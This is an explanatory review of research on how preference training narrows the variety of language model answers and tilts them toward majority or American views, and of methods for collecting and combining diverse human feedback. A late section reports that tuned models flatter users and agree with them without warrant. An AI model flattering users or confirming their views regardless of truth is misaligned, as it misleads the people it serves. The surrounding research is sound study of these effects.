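Even a perfectly representative pool of raters can produce a one-sided model. If 60% of users and 60% of raters prefer the short answer, training with a β of 0.1 gives odds of 58 to 1 in its favor, so the model almost never gives the long list that 40% of people want. Xu, Santosh and Plank point out that training on merged labels rewards a model equally for a decisive choice whether or not the raters agreed.

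Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling such disagreements. Each answer had two or more raters, and their ratings differed for about 85% of the answers. A model trained on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a model trained on the majority's label. Some of this gain may come from having more data, since keeping every rating gave about 5,500 examples instead of at most 1,761. Lower toxicity also doesn't necessarily mean that a model expresses a wider range of views.

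Reward models have particular trouble with answers that people disagree about. To study this, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected unusually many judgments per item. For each of 50 open-ended requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, and another 25 judged each of 10 pairs of answers. Most preference datasets have one to five judgments per item, which is too few to distinguish real disagreement from careless rating.

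The researchers compared average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. The scores followed human ratings less closely when people disagreed about an answer or when the answers were similar in quality. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because when all the answers have nearly the same average rating, even an excellent reward model has little variation to predict, and small errors can change their ranking.

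The reward model's errors still matter for training. Suppose people like two answers equally on average, but the reward model mistakenly scores one half a point higher. With a β of 0.1, the formula turns that half point into odds of about 150 to 1 in favor of that answer. The trained model may therefore almost never give the other answer, even if no group of raters voted against it.

### A shared liking for familiar text

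In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) identify a cause that would remain even with a perfect reward model. They call it typicality bias, the tendency to prefer conventional, predictable text. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar things and are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read.

To measure the bias, the researchers needed answers that differed in familiarity but not in accuracy. They found 6,874 pairs in HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which annotators had rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. As a measure of familiarity, they used the probability that a pretrained model would write the answer, and they described raters' scores as

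$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here *r*_true is the real usefulness of the answer, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. An α of zero would mean that familiarity made no difference. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

Putting this score into the solution of the training objective gives

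$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

When two answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for both, so only the exponent changes their relative probability. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and a joke that the pretrained model wrote three times as often as another becomes nine times as likely as the other. Training therefore makes common answers more common even when they are no more useful.

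The measured values of α shouldn't be used directly in this formula, because the researchers estimated α from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The size of the effect in a real training run is therefore uncertain. Some of the measured bias may also reflect good judgment, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer writing may be more predictable.

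If most people share the bias, neither recruiting a wider range of raters nor collecting more data will remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, because it is in the preferences themselves. Rater identifiers can't reveal it, just as they can't reveal a universal liking for long answers.

### How similar are models' answers?

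Jiang and colleagues also measured how far answers have converged. They selected 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, such as one for a metaphor about time, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They sampled each answer at random from the model's probabilities, with the temperature set to allow a lot of variation. They scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

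In 79% of cases, the 50 answers from one model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Most of the 1,250 metaphors about time described it as a river or a weaver. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. An arena that shows users answers from two companies may therefore offer less choice than it seems to.

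Random pairs of answers from the whole collection had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, but they are an imperfect baseline because most of the pairs answered different requests and so were bound to differ more. The study also had no human answers to the same requests for comparison. Even so, it is striking that 1,250 attempts at a metaphor produced two main ideas.

Using a higher temperature and a sampling method designed to increase variety helped only a little, and 61% of answer pairs still scored above 0.8. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. Randomness may not be enough because, on some tasks, the model's internal scores implied odds of over a million to one, which no permitted temperature setting could even out.

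*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that, depending on the task, some models' outputs vary more than the human or other data they should match.

*Artificial Hivemind* can't establish what causes the similarity, because it compares finished models whose makers mostly keep their training private. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be shared data or training on other models' answers. Researchers have to compare the same model before and after preference training to find out whether that training is responsible.

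### Which training stage makes answers uniform?

The open Olmo 3 models allow this comparison because Ai2 published a copy after every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers and measured how much their meanings differed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had earlier done something similar with poems by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The table gives the share of the pretrained model's variety that remained after each stage:

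| Model | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Tülu 3 70B (poems only) | 46% | 24% | – |

Instruction tuning caused the largest loss of variety in all three, and DPO caused a further large loss in two. DPO may have changed Olmo 3 Think so little because it had already lost most of its variety. The two studies used different measures and tasks, so the percentages for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 aren't strictly comparable.

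Other comparisons disagree about which training stages reduce variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety in the older OLMo-2-7B fell after every stage, on two sets of prompts. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Probably no single stage is responsible, since the result depends on the model and on what it learned earlier.

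Human raters made almost none of the preference judgments for Olmo 3 or Tülu 3, so they can't have directly caused much of the loss of variety in either model. Narrow AI-written data is a better explanation. Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version continued from there with examples from a wider set of sources, including several GPT models, and recovered about 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers to draw examples from several models with different training. The comparison supports this advice but doesn't prove it, since the two versions differ in more than the number of sources. Both versions ended with about the same amount of variety, so broader examples may slow the loss without preventing it.

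Training examples can directly shape a model's habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno studied an open model that kept writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. They traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. A developer could remove such stories without collecting new feedback.

The format of a chat can also narrow answers. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers separating the user's text from the model's reduce variety in stories and other open-ended writing, even at high temperatures. Some of the difference between a pretrained model and a chat model may therefore come from these markers rather than from raters' preferences.

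Olmo 3 Think's variety rose slightly during its last stage, reinforcement learning, although the amplification formula alone would suggest otherwise. This stage has no penalty for drift, and in theory a model that simply maximises its reward always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. Variety probably rose because the stage mostly rewards answers that pass a check, so many different correct answers can earn the same reward. Models that went straight from pretraining to this kind of training kept 93% of their variety on average, but they were much less useful. They solved only 50% to 61% of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Olmo 3 Think.

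These studies suggest that narrow human feedback is one cause of uniform answers, but that answers can also become uniform without it. Developers should therefore not expect diversifying the raters alone to restore the model's variety.

### Dialects, languages and national opinions

A loss of variety can also affect some users more than others. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared nine models built on Llama 2 and Mistral at different stages of training. Four had been through preference training, three of them using preferences supplied by GPT-4.

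For English dialects, the researchers used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The models read the hints and had to guess too. Before instruction tuning, they did poorly on American, Indian and Nigerian English alike, with accuracy of about 5% to 8% and gaps of about one point. Training improved all three, but unequally:

| Instruction-tuned version of Mistral | American | Nigerian | Indian |
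|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 points | +20.3 points | +15.2 points |
| OpenChat | +36.3 points | +27.9 points | +20.3 points |

The largest gap between dialects grew to 17.1 points. The model improved for speakers of Indian English but worked less well for them than for Americans. Preference training afterwards changed the results much less, so raters' choices explain little of this gap.

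Training also helped in many other languages, and instruction data again seemed to be the reason. About 13% of the examples for Tülu 2 were not in English, although its developers had intended to train on English. Tülu 2 improved in reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, got worse at finding answers in a text in six of the nine. Both models got worse at finding answers in Bengali texts. Tülu's data had only 71 Bengali examples, and Zephyr's had none.

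The results on opinions point more towards the preferences of a narrow group. Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Answers from pretrained Llama 2 agreed slightly more with Nigerians than with Americans, by 2.5 points, while those from the chat version agreed more with Americans, by 3.5 points. Between the two versions, the tilt towards American over Jordanian opinion grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points. The other models also moved towards American opinion relative to Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to Germany or Australia. Meta hadn't released the version of Llama 2 between instruction tuning and preference training, so outsiders couldn't tell which stage caused the shift in that model.

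A reward model's bias doesn't always reach the model it trains. The reward model for Starling, another of the four, scored almost every country below the United States on questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans (correlation 0.93). But the trained Starling model didn't learn this ranking. It still rated countries much as other models built on Mistral did, probably because such questions had not come up in preference training. Pretraining thus determines much of what a model does in areas the feedback doesn't cover. Xu, Santosh and Plank likewise think pretraining data probably influences a model's values more than preference data does.

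These are small models from 2023, and the gaps may be different in current ones. The tests on Olmo 3 are more recent, though they didn't cover dialects. On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values or controversial subjects, Olmo 3 Think lost 78% of its variety, one of the largest losses on any task. Karouzos and colleagues warn that their measure shows whether answers have become more alike but not which perspectives have disappeared. Think's 16 answers to these prompts still contradicted one another, which could mean it kept several points of view or was just inconsistent. The Instruct version's answers contradicted one another less, so the opinions it expressed had probably converged too.

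### When uniform answers are an improvement

Some loss of variety is useful, because someone who asks for the boiling point of water at sea level doesn't want 16 different answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this useful loss from the rest by measuring variety twice, first across all 16 of a model's answers and then only among the correct ones. Any loss that disappears in the second measurement came from the model making fewer mistakes.

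| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, the model had mostly just stopped writing faulty programs, but on IFEval it had lost many acceptable ways of doing what the user asked. A developer who looked only at the overall loss of variety would have treated both results as the same problem.

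Amplifying the majority can also help when disagreement comes from mistakes. If 70% of raters recognise the correct answer and 30% misread the question, a model that reproduced their votes exactly would be wrong 30% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on about 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. In their experiments, quality fell when they moved too far towards reproducing every preference in proportion to how common it was.

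Uniformity becomes harmful again when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than using a single answer. The models' most frequent answer was often the misconception, so sampling more answers made it more likely to be chosen.

The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in stories. The pretrained Olmo 3 produced the equivalent of about seven distinct stories in 16 attempts, while the finished Think and Instruct versions produced fewer than three. But an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. A finished model is the better choice for someone who wants one story, but if 30 pupils each ask it for a story, their teacher may end up reading the same few plots.

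## How can feedback be made more diverse, and can training keep the differences?

A project can recruit raters from every region and age group and still collect uniform feedback, because raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. A team at Meta measured this problem and built a public dataset, Community Alignment, to reduce it. Whether a trained model keeps the differences between raters also depends on how the developer combines their choices.

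### What people chose and what models wrote

To describe the values an answer expresses, Zhang and colleagues borrowed two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who derived them from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll:

- Traditional values stress religion, family ties, authority and national pride. At the other end of the scale, secular-rational values stress reason, evidence and individual choice.
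- Survival values stress economic and physical security and go with low trust in outsiders. At the other end, self-expression values stress autonomy, tolerance, the environment and a say in decisions.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as how to get over stage fright, with four answers to each. On most requests, two answers came from opposite ends of one of these scales and a third was balanced. The fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer.

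The researchers scored each choice 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression end, 0.5 for balanced and 0 for the opposite end, then averaged each person's scores. They also had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to place those answers on the scales. People's scores were spread widely around the middle. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side, in a range that included only 41% of people's scores. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned the other way.

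The 41% figure probably exaggerates the gap. The main analysis excluded every choice of the default Llama answer, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India. About 14 of an American's 20 requests would have used these two scales, so only about three choices per scale remained after the exclusion. An average of three choices varies a lot by chance, and people's averages would have looked spread out even if they had all shared the same tastes. The models' averages covered many more answers and so varied less. The default answer's popularity also suggests that many people are content with what models already write. Still, when people chose another answer, they picked from both ends of the scales, and models rarely write answers from one of those ends.

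### A preference for an answer nobody wrote

Take again the person who has lost a parent and wants a reply that draws on faith. Let *f* be how much a reply does so and *w* how much a rater wants it to. For two replies that are otherwise equally good, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\big(w\,(f_A-f_B)\big)$$

If reply A draws on faith and reply B doesn't, so that the difference is 1, a devout rater with a *w* of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and a rater with a *w* of −2 picks it 12% of the time. If both replies are secular, the difference is zero and each rater picks A half the time, whatever their *w*. The two raters' votes then look the same, and collecting more of them doesn't help tell the raters apart.

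When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers independently from a model, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average across models, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Changing the temperature did not consistently improve these rates. If every answer were equally likely to be traditional, the 15% rate would imply a chance of about 4% per answer, because 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. A project would then have to show each rater about 22 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

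One of the requests was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent replies all opened with "Of course!", and three then immediately asked what was on the user's mind or what the user was putting off.

### Writing four answers together

Negatively correlated sampling means generating a set of answers in which including one answer makes similar ones less likely. Independent draws can't do this, because the model writes each answer without seeing the others. Zhang and colleagues instead had one model write four answers in a single reply. Their prompt was "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", followed by an instruction on how to mark where each answer starts. When the model writes the third answer, the first two are already in its context, so it can make the third different.

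Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the prompt doesn't mention religion, security or any other particular value. GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinating user now disagreed. One treated the urge to chat as a sign that the user needed a break, while another warned that chatting might be one more way to delay and suggested five minutes of work.

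The method takes an open project almost no work, since the operator of a chat interface can add the instruction to the system prompt. But about four sets in ten still had no traditional answer, and a request for diverse values may not produce answers that differ in length or technical level. A developer who cares about those differences should probably name them in the instruction. The set should also include the model's ordinary answer, so that the many people who like it best can choose it.

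### Does the variety help training?

Training on PRISM's answers had failed to teach models an AI judge's consistent preference for one kind of value. That test was part of a larger comparison in which the judge, GPT-4o, chose among three sets of candidate responses to PRISM's opening requests: independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and varied answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together.

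The researchers tried to teach the judge's taste to two Llama models in four ways. One was to put ten of the chosen answers in the prompt. The others were training the model to imitate the chosen answers, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and learns from those that score above the group's average. GPT-4o then judged whether the adapted model expressed the value better than the original did. A model that had learned nothing would win about half the time. DPO gave these win rates for the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters:

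| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Across the three training methods, win rates mostly rose from near chance to between 70% and 90%. Secular-rational values were harder to teach, with win rates of only 55% to 70%. Putting examples in the prompt was unreliable even when the answers were varied, and win rates ranged from 43% to 86%.

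The fairest comparison is between the two sets that Llama generated, because only the sampling differed. PRISM's answers were also shorter and came from older models. GPT-4o's judgments matched hand labels only 78% to 86% of the time, but it labelled and graded all three sets.

It is easier to learn from an AI judge with one fixed preference than from many people whose choices are inconsistent. The win rates also measure how strongly an answer expresses a value, and an answer can do that while being unhelpful or false. Zhang and colleagues regard their positive result as weaker evidence than their negative one. If a model can't learn two such broad scales from a dataset, the dataset has a serious fault, but success on them doesn't show that the method would capture other differences, such as those in humour or politics.

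### The Community Alignment dataset

The team then used the same sampling method with human raters to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons, each a choice among four answers, from 3,603 paid raters in the five survey countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the answers are varied and the fourth is the default. The team instructed raters to follow their own opinions instead of guessing what the company would value. Raters also explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons.

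At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where people disagree, which a single vote can't show. But ten votes give only a rough estimate of how opinion is divided among all users. If 70% of all users prefer an answer, it could easily get anywhere from five to nine votes out of ten.

The researchers wanted raters who resembled each country's generative AI users, and they describe in detail how they fell short. About 69% of the Indian raters were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. All raters had to know some English, and about three-quarters of the American raters had completed higher education. A second round of recruitment targeted missing groups, and the team then defined a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not education. None of the five countries is in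 Africa or East Asia.

Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend defining the population first, setting quotas for its groups, and weighting the answers afterwards, as survey researchers do. If women are 30% of raters but half of users, each woman's vote would count about 1.7 times (0.5/0.3) and each man's about 0.7 times (0.5/0.7). Weighting keeps every vote, whereas using a balanced subset discards some. But weighting magnifies chance results in a small group and can't supply the views of people who weren't recruited.

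### Three ways to train on a disagreement

Suppose a project has recruited well and finds that 70 of its 100 users like the short answer about dense bread (A) and 30 like the long list of causes (B). This time there is also a combined answer (C), which explains the two likeliest causes and then briefly lists the others. The two groups' scores are:

| Answer | The 70 users | The 30 users |
|---|---|---|
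| A, short | 3 | 0 |
| B, long list | 0 | 3 |
| C, combined | 2 | 2 |

Standard training pools all the votes and fits one reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A beats C in 55% of the pooled votes and B in 68%, and C beats B in 70%. The best-fitting scores put A 0.11 points above C and 0.85 above B. If the starting model is equally likely to write each answer and β is 0.1, the trained model writes A about 75% of the time, C about 25% and B almost never. The 30 users get an average score of 0.5, compared with 2.75 for the other 70.

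Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward must leave such a group short. They compare the score a group gets from the shared model with what it would get from a model trained only for that group, and show that the difference is at least

$$\text{constant}\times\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{\beta^2}$$

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is the group's share of the raters. The guaranteed loss is therefore larger for small, unusual groups. In a test on film reviews, a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but did not keep it short.

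Their alternative fits a separate reward for each group and doesn't need to know the groups in advance. It uses expectation–maximization, which alternates between two steps: estimate which group's reward best explains each rater's votes, then refit each group's reward to the raters who seem to belong to it. The developer then trains one language model for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

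In the bread example, this model writes C about 99% of the time. It doesn't give either group its favourite, so both still fall short of what their own model would give them:

| Training method | The 70 users | The 30 users | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | 2.75 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| A reward per group, serving the worst off | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A reward per person | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

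With a reward per person, the model writes A for some users and B for others. The scores are for a developer who has learned everyone's taste perfectly, which gets harder as the groups get smaller. A pooled reward needs only votes. Group rewards need either a record of each rater's group or several votes from each rater, linked by an identifier. Personal rewards need many votes from each person and a way to recognise that person later.

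### How much do personal models add?

Little data is available on individual raters. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) left out PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations, and the remaining 1,287 still had only about six each. The median Community Alignment rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, so that dataset is a better test.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted reward models to both datasets. Their method splits a person's reward into a shared part and a personal part:

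$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)\cdot(\bar v+d_u)$$

Here *e* is the list of numbers an existing reward model uses to represent an answer. The weights *v̄* are the same for everyone, and *d_u* is the adjustment for person *u*. Setting every *d_u* to zero shows what the personal adjustments contribute.

The researchers used Community Alignment data from 200 people who had judged answers in English. The median person had 225 preference pairs (one choice among four answers yields three pairs). The existing reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices, and the new one predicted 67%. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and it didn't help even for people with more than 250 pairs. For newcomers, a personal adjustment based on five pairs lowered accuracy by about one percentage point compared with the shared reward alone. The personal part did not reliably improve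 accuracy on PRISM either.

The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. With simulated raters who had opposing tastes, one shared reward predicted 52% of choices, while personal rewards predicted 91%. The method also recovered an artificial disagreement added to PRISM's data. So the real datasets probably contain no large, simple differences of this kind, though they could contain weaker ones or ones that the underlying reward model doesn't represent. This result also fits the suspicion that chance produced part of the spread in Meta's survey. Eldagla and colleagues trained only reward models, so they didn't test whether a chat model trained on Community Alignment would serve people better.

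They also found an error that had inflated the results of LoRe, an earlier personalization method. Its published code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the reward model could identify the rejected answer by its brackets. After they corrected the format, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%. Accuracy as high as 98% is suspicious on a question of taste, so anyone who merges preference data from several sources should check for such formatting differences.

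Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with people in *PRISM-X*. They invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM votes, and the third was trained on the same votes plus a short code for each person. The fourth was an untuned Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt.

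| Model | Share of first answers chosen as best | Rating out of 100, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled votes | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | – |
| User described in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on the pooled votes, and the personal codes added about 1.5 points. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the difference between personal and pooled training could have been due to chance. Pooling votes from people with conflicting preferences didn't make the model noticeably worse for individuals.

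The experiment didn't include a model trained on the same number of votes from a narrow group, so it doesn't show that the pool's diversity caused the improvement. Answer length also accounts for part of the improvement. The tuned models wrote longer answers, and each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen. Adjusting for length shrank the pooled model's advantage considerably, but the personal model kept a clear lead over the ordinary one. The prompted models wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of why they did poorly. Larger models may also make better use of a user description.

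Individual habits may become visible only over many judgments. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who labelled pairs of sentences and explained their decisions. Software identified the annotator 57% of the time from one label and explanation, compared with 25% by guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50. The task is quite different from rating a chatbot, but the result suggests that six conversations are too few to learn how someone judges.

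### Privacy, stereotypes and flattery

The same result raises a privacy concern, because a history long enough to reveal someone's taste may also be long enough to identify them. A personal model also has to identify its user. People object less when they supply the information deliberately. On average, participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that learn from ratings or stated wishes at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits. A project offering personalisation should therefore ask users to rate answers or write down what they want.

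Group rewards need less data on each person, but they can turn into stereotypes. In Meta's survey, Zhang and colleagues found large differences within each country and little difference between countries on these everyday requests, so a separate model for each nation would have missed most of the variation. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that methods that combine several community models assume each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Grouping people by how they vote avoids assumptions about demographics, but a person may side with one group on recipes and another on religion.

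Simulating the missing people with an AI model is even riskier. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it rank the same conversations. It picked the person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When simulated users held their own conversations, they kept to general policy debates such as remote work and avoided subjects that real participants raised, such as abortion and immigration. The simulation did reproduce the overall order of the four models, so it may be useful for a rough first comparison, but it can't replace people whose views a dataset lacks.

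A model that learns what someone likes may also learn to agree with them. On a 10-point scale, an AI grader scored the two tuned models in *PRISM-X* half a point higher than the others for flattery and unwarranted agreement, and participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of it. In conversations with people, more flattering messages from either side tended to get more flattering replies. Both the pooled and personal models tended to flatter, so the study doesn't show that personal training makes the problem worse. But a personal model could be especially harmful because it can learn a user's views and confirm them. Kirk and colleagues warn that training on immediate approval may narrow the range of perspectives people encounter, though their experiment was too short to measure this.

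### Who chooses the rule?

A developer can't decide how to combine the votes from the votes alone. In the bread example, pooling gives a higher average score, but the worst-off rule gives a fairer result. Choosing between them means deciding how much the 70 users should give up for the other 30. The worst-off rule would also let a tiny group with extreme tastes determine the model for everyone.

That rule also compares scores between groups, but the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the gaps between scores within each group. Adding 3 to all the scores of the 30 users would change none of the predicted votes. Their scores would then be 3 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C. The lowest score for A across the two groups would be 3, compared with 2 for C, so the rule would choose A. A developer has to set a common zero before comparing groups, for example by giving the starting model's usual answer a score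 of zero for everyone. Even then, a one-point gap may not matter equally to both groups.

Bias-adjusted DPO shows how much can depend on whether training keeps or removes a rater's leaning. It uses a number for each rater as a small personal reward covering a single feature, such as length. A personal model uses that number to suit the rater, whereas Ferrara and colleagues use it to remove the rater's leaning from the shared model. They tested this on answers signed with names that signal gender and race, using simulated raters who favoured certain names. After ordinary DPO, a model that had used the names equally used the favoured kind 96% of the time. The adjusted method removed 81% to 95% of that shift.

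Few people would call a preference for certain names a sign of quality, but it is less clear whether a preference based on length is one. The votes don't determine whether a preference shared by all raters is a bias. Moving an amount *c* from the raters' shared bias into the reward leaves every predicted vote the same but multiplies the model's odds of writing the favoured kind of answer by e^(c/β). Ferrara and colleagues describe deciding what counts as bias as a normative choice that the labels do not determine.

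A company usually makes such decisions privately. An open project can publish its rule, the target population and the individual votes, so that others can train a model using a different rule. Ali and colleagues found that the rating scale and the training method also changed their results, so a project should publish these too. When there has to be one answer, Xu, Santosh and Plank suggest following courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and record the dissenting opinions. A dataset could similarly store the minority's choice and reasons beside the final label.

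The answers to some questions shouldn't depend on preferences. Suppose the baker asks whether Claire, who has coeliac disease, can eat an ordinary wheat loaf made with sourdough. She can't, and the model should say so even if most raters, or the baker, would prefer to hear yes. Training with a separate reward for each person would be especially dangerous here, because the model could learn to say yes only to the people who want to hear it.

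A developer can apply common standards before asking anyone for a preference. Software or qualified reviewers remove candidate responses that are false or dangerous, and raters then choose among the rest. The model's answers can still vary in length, tone and the values they appeal to. The developer needs to repeat the checks when the model is in use, since training may push it towards answers that no rater saw.

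The line between facts and values can be hard to draw. One test request in Meta's training experiments was whether organic food is better and healthier than genetically modified food. The answer about health should depend on evidence, not on the user's values. But which food is better also depends on how much someone cares about price, tradition or farming methods, so a model could reasonably give different people different answers to that part.
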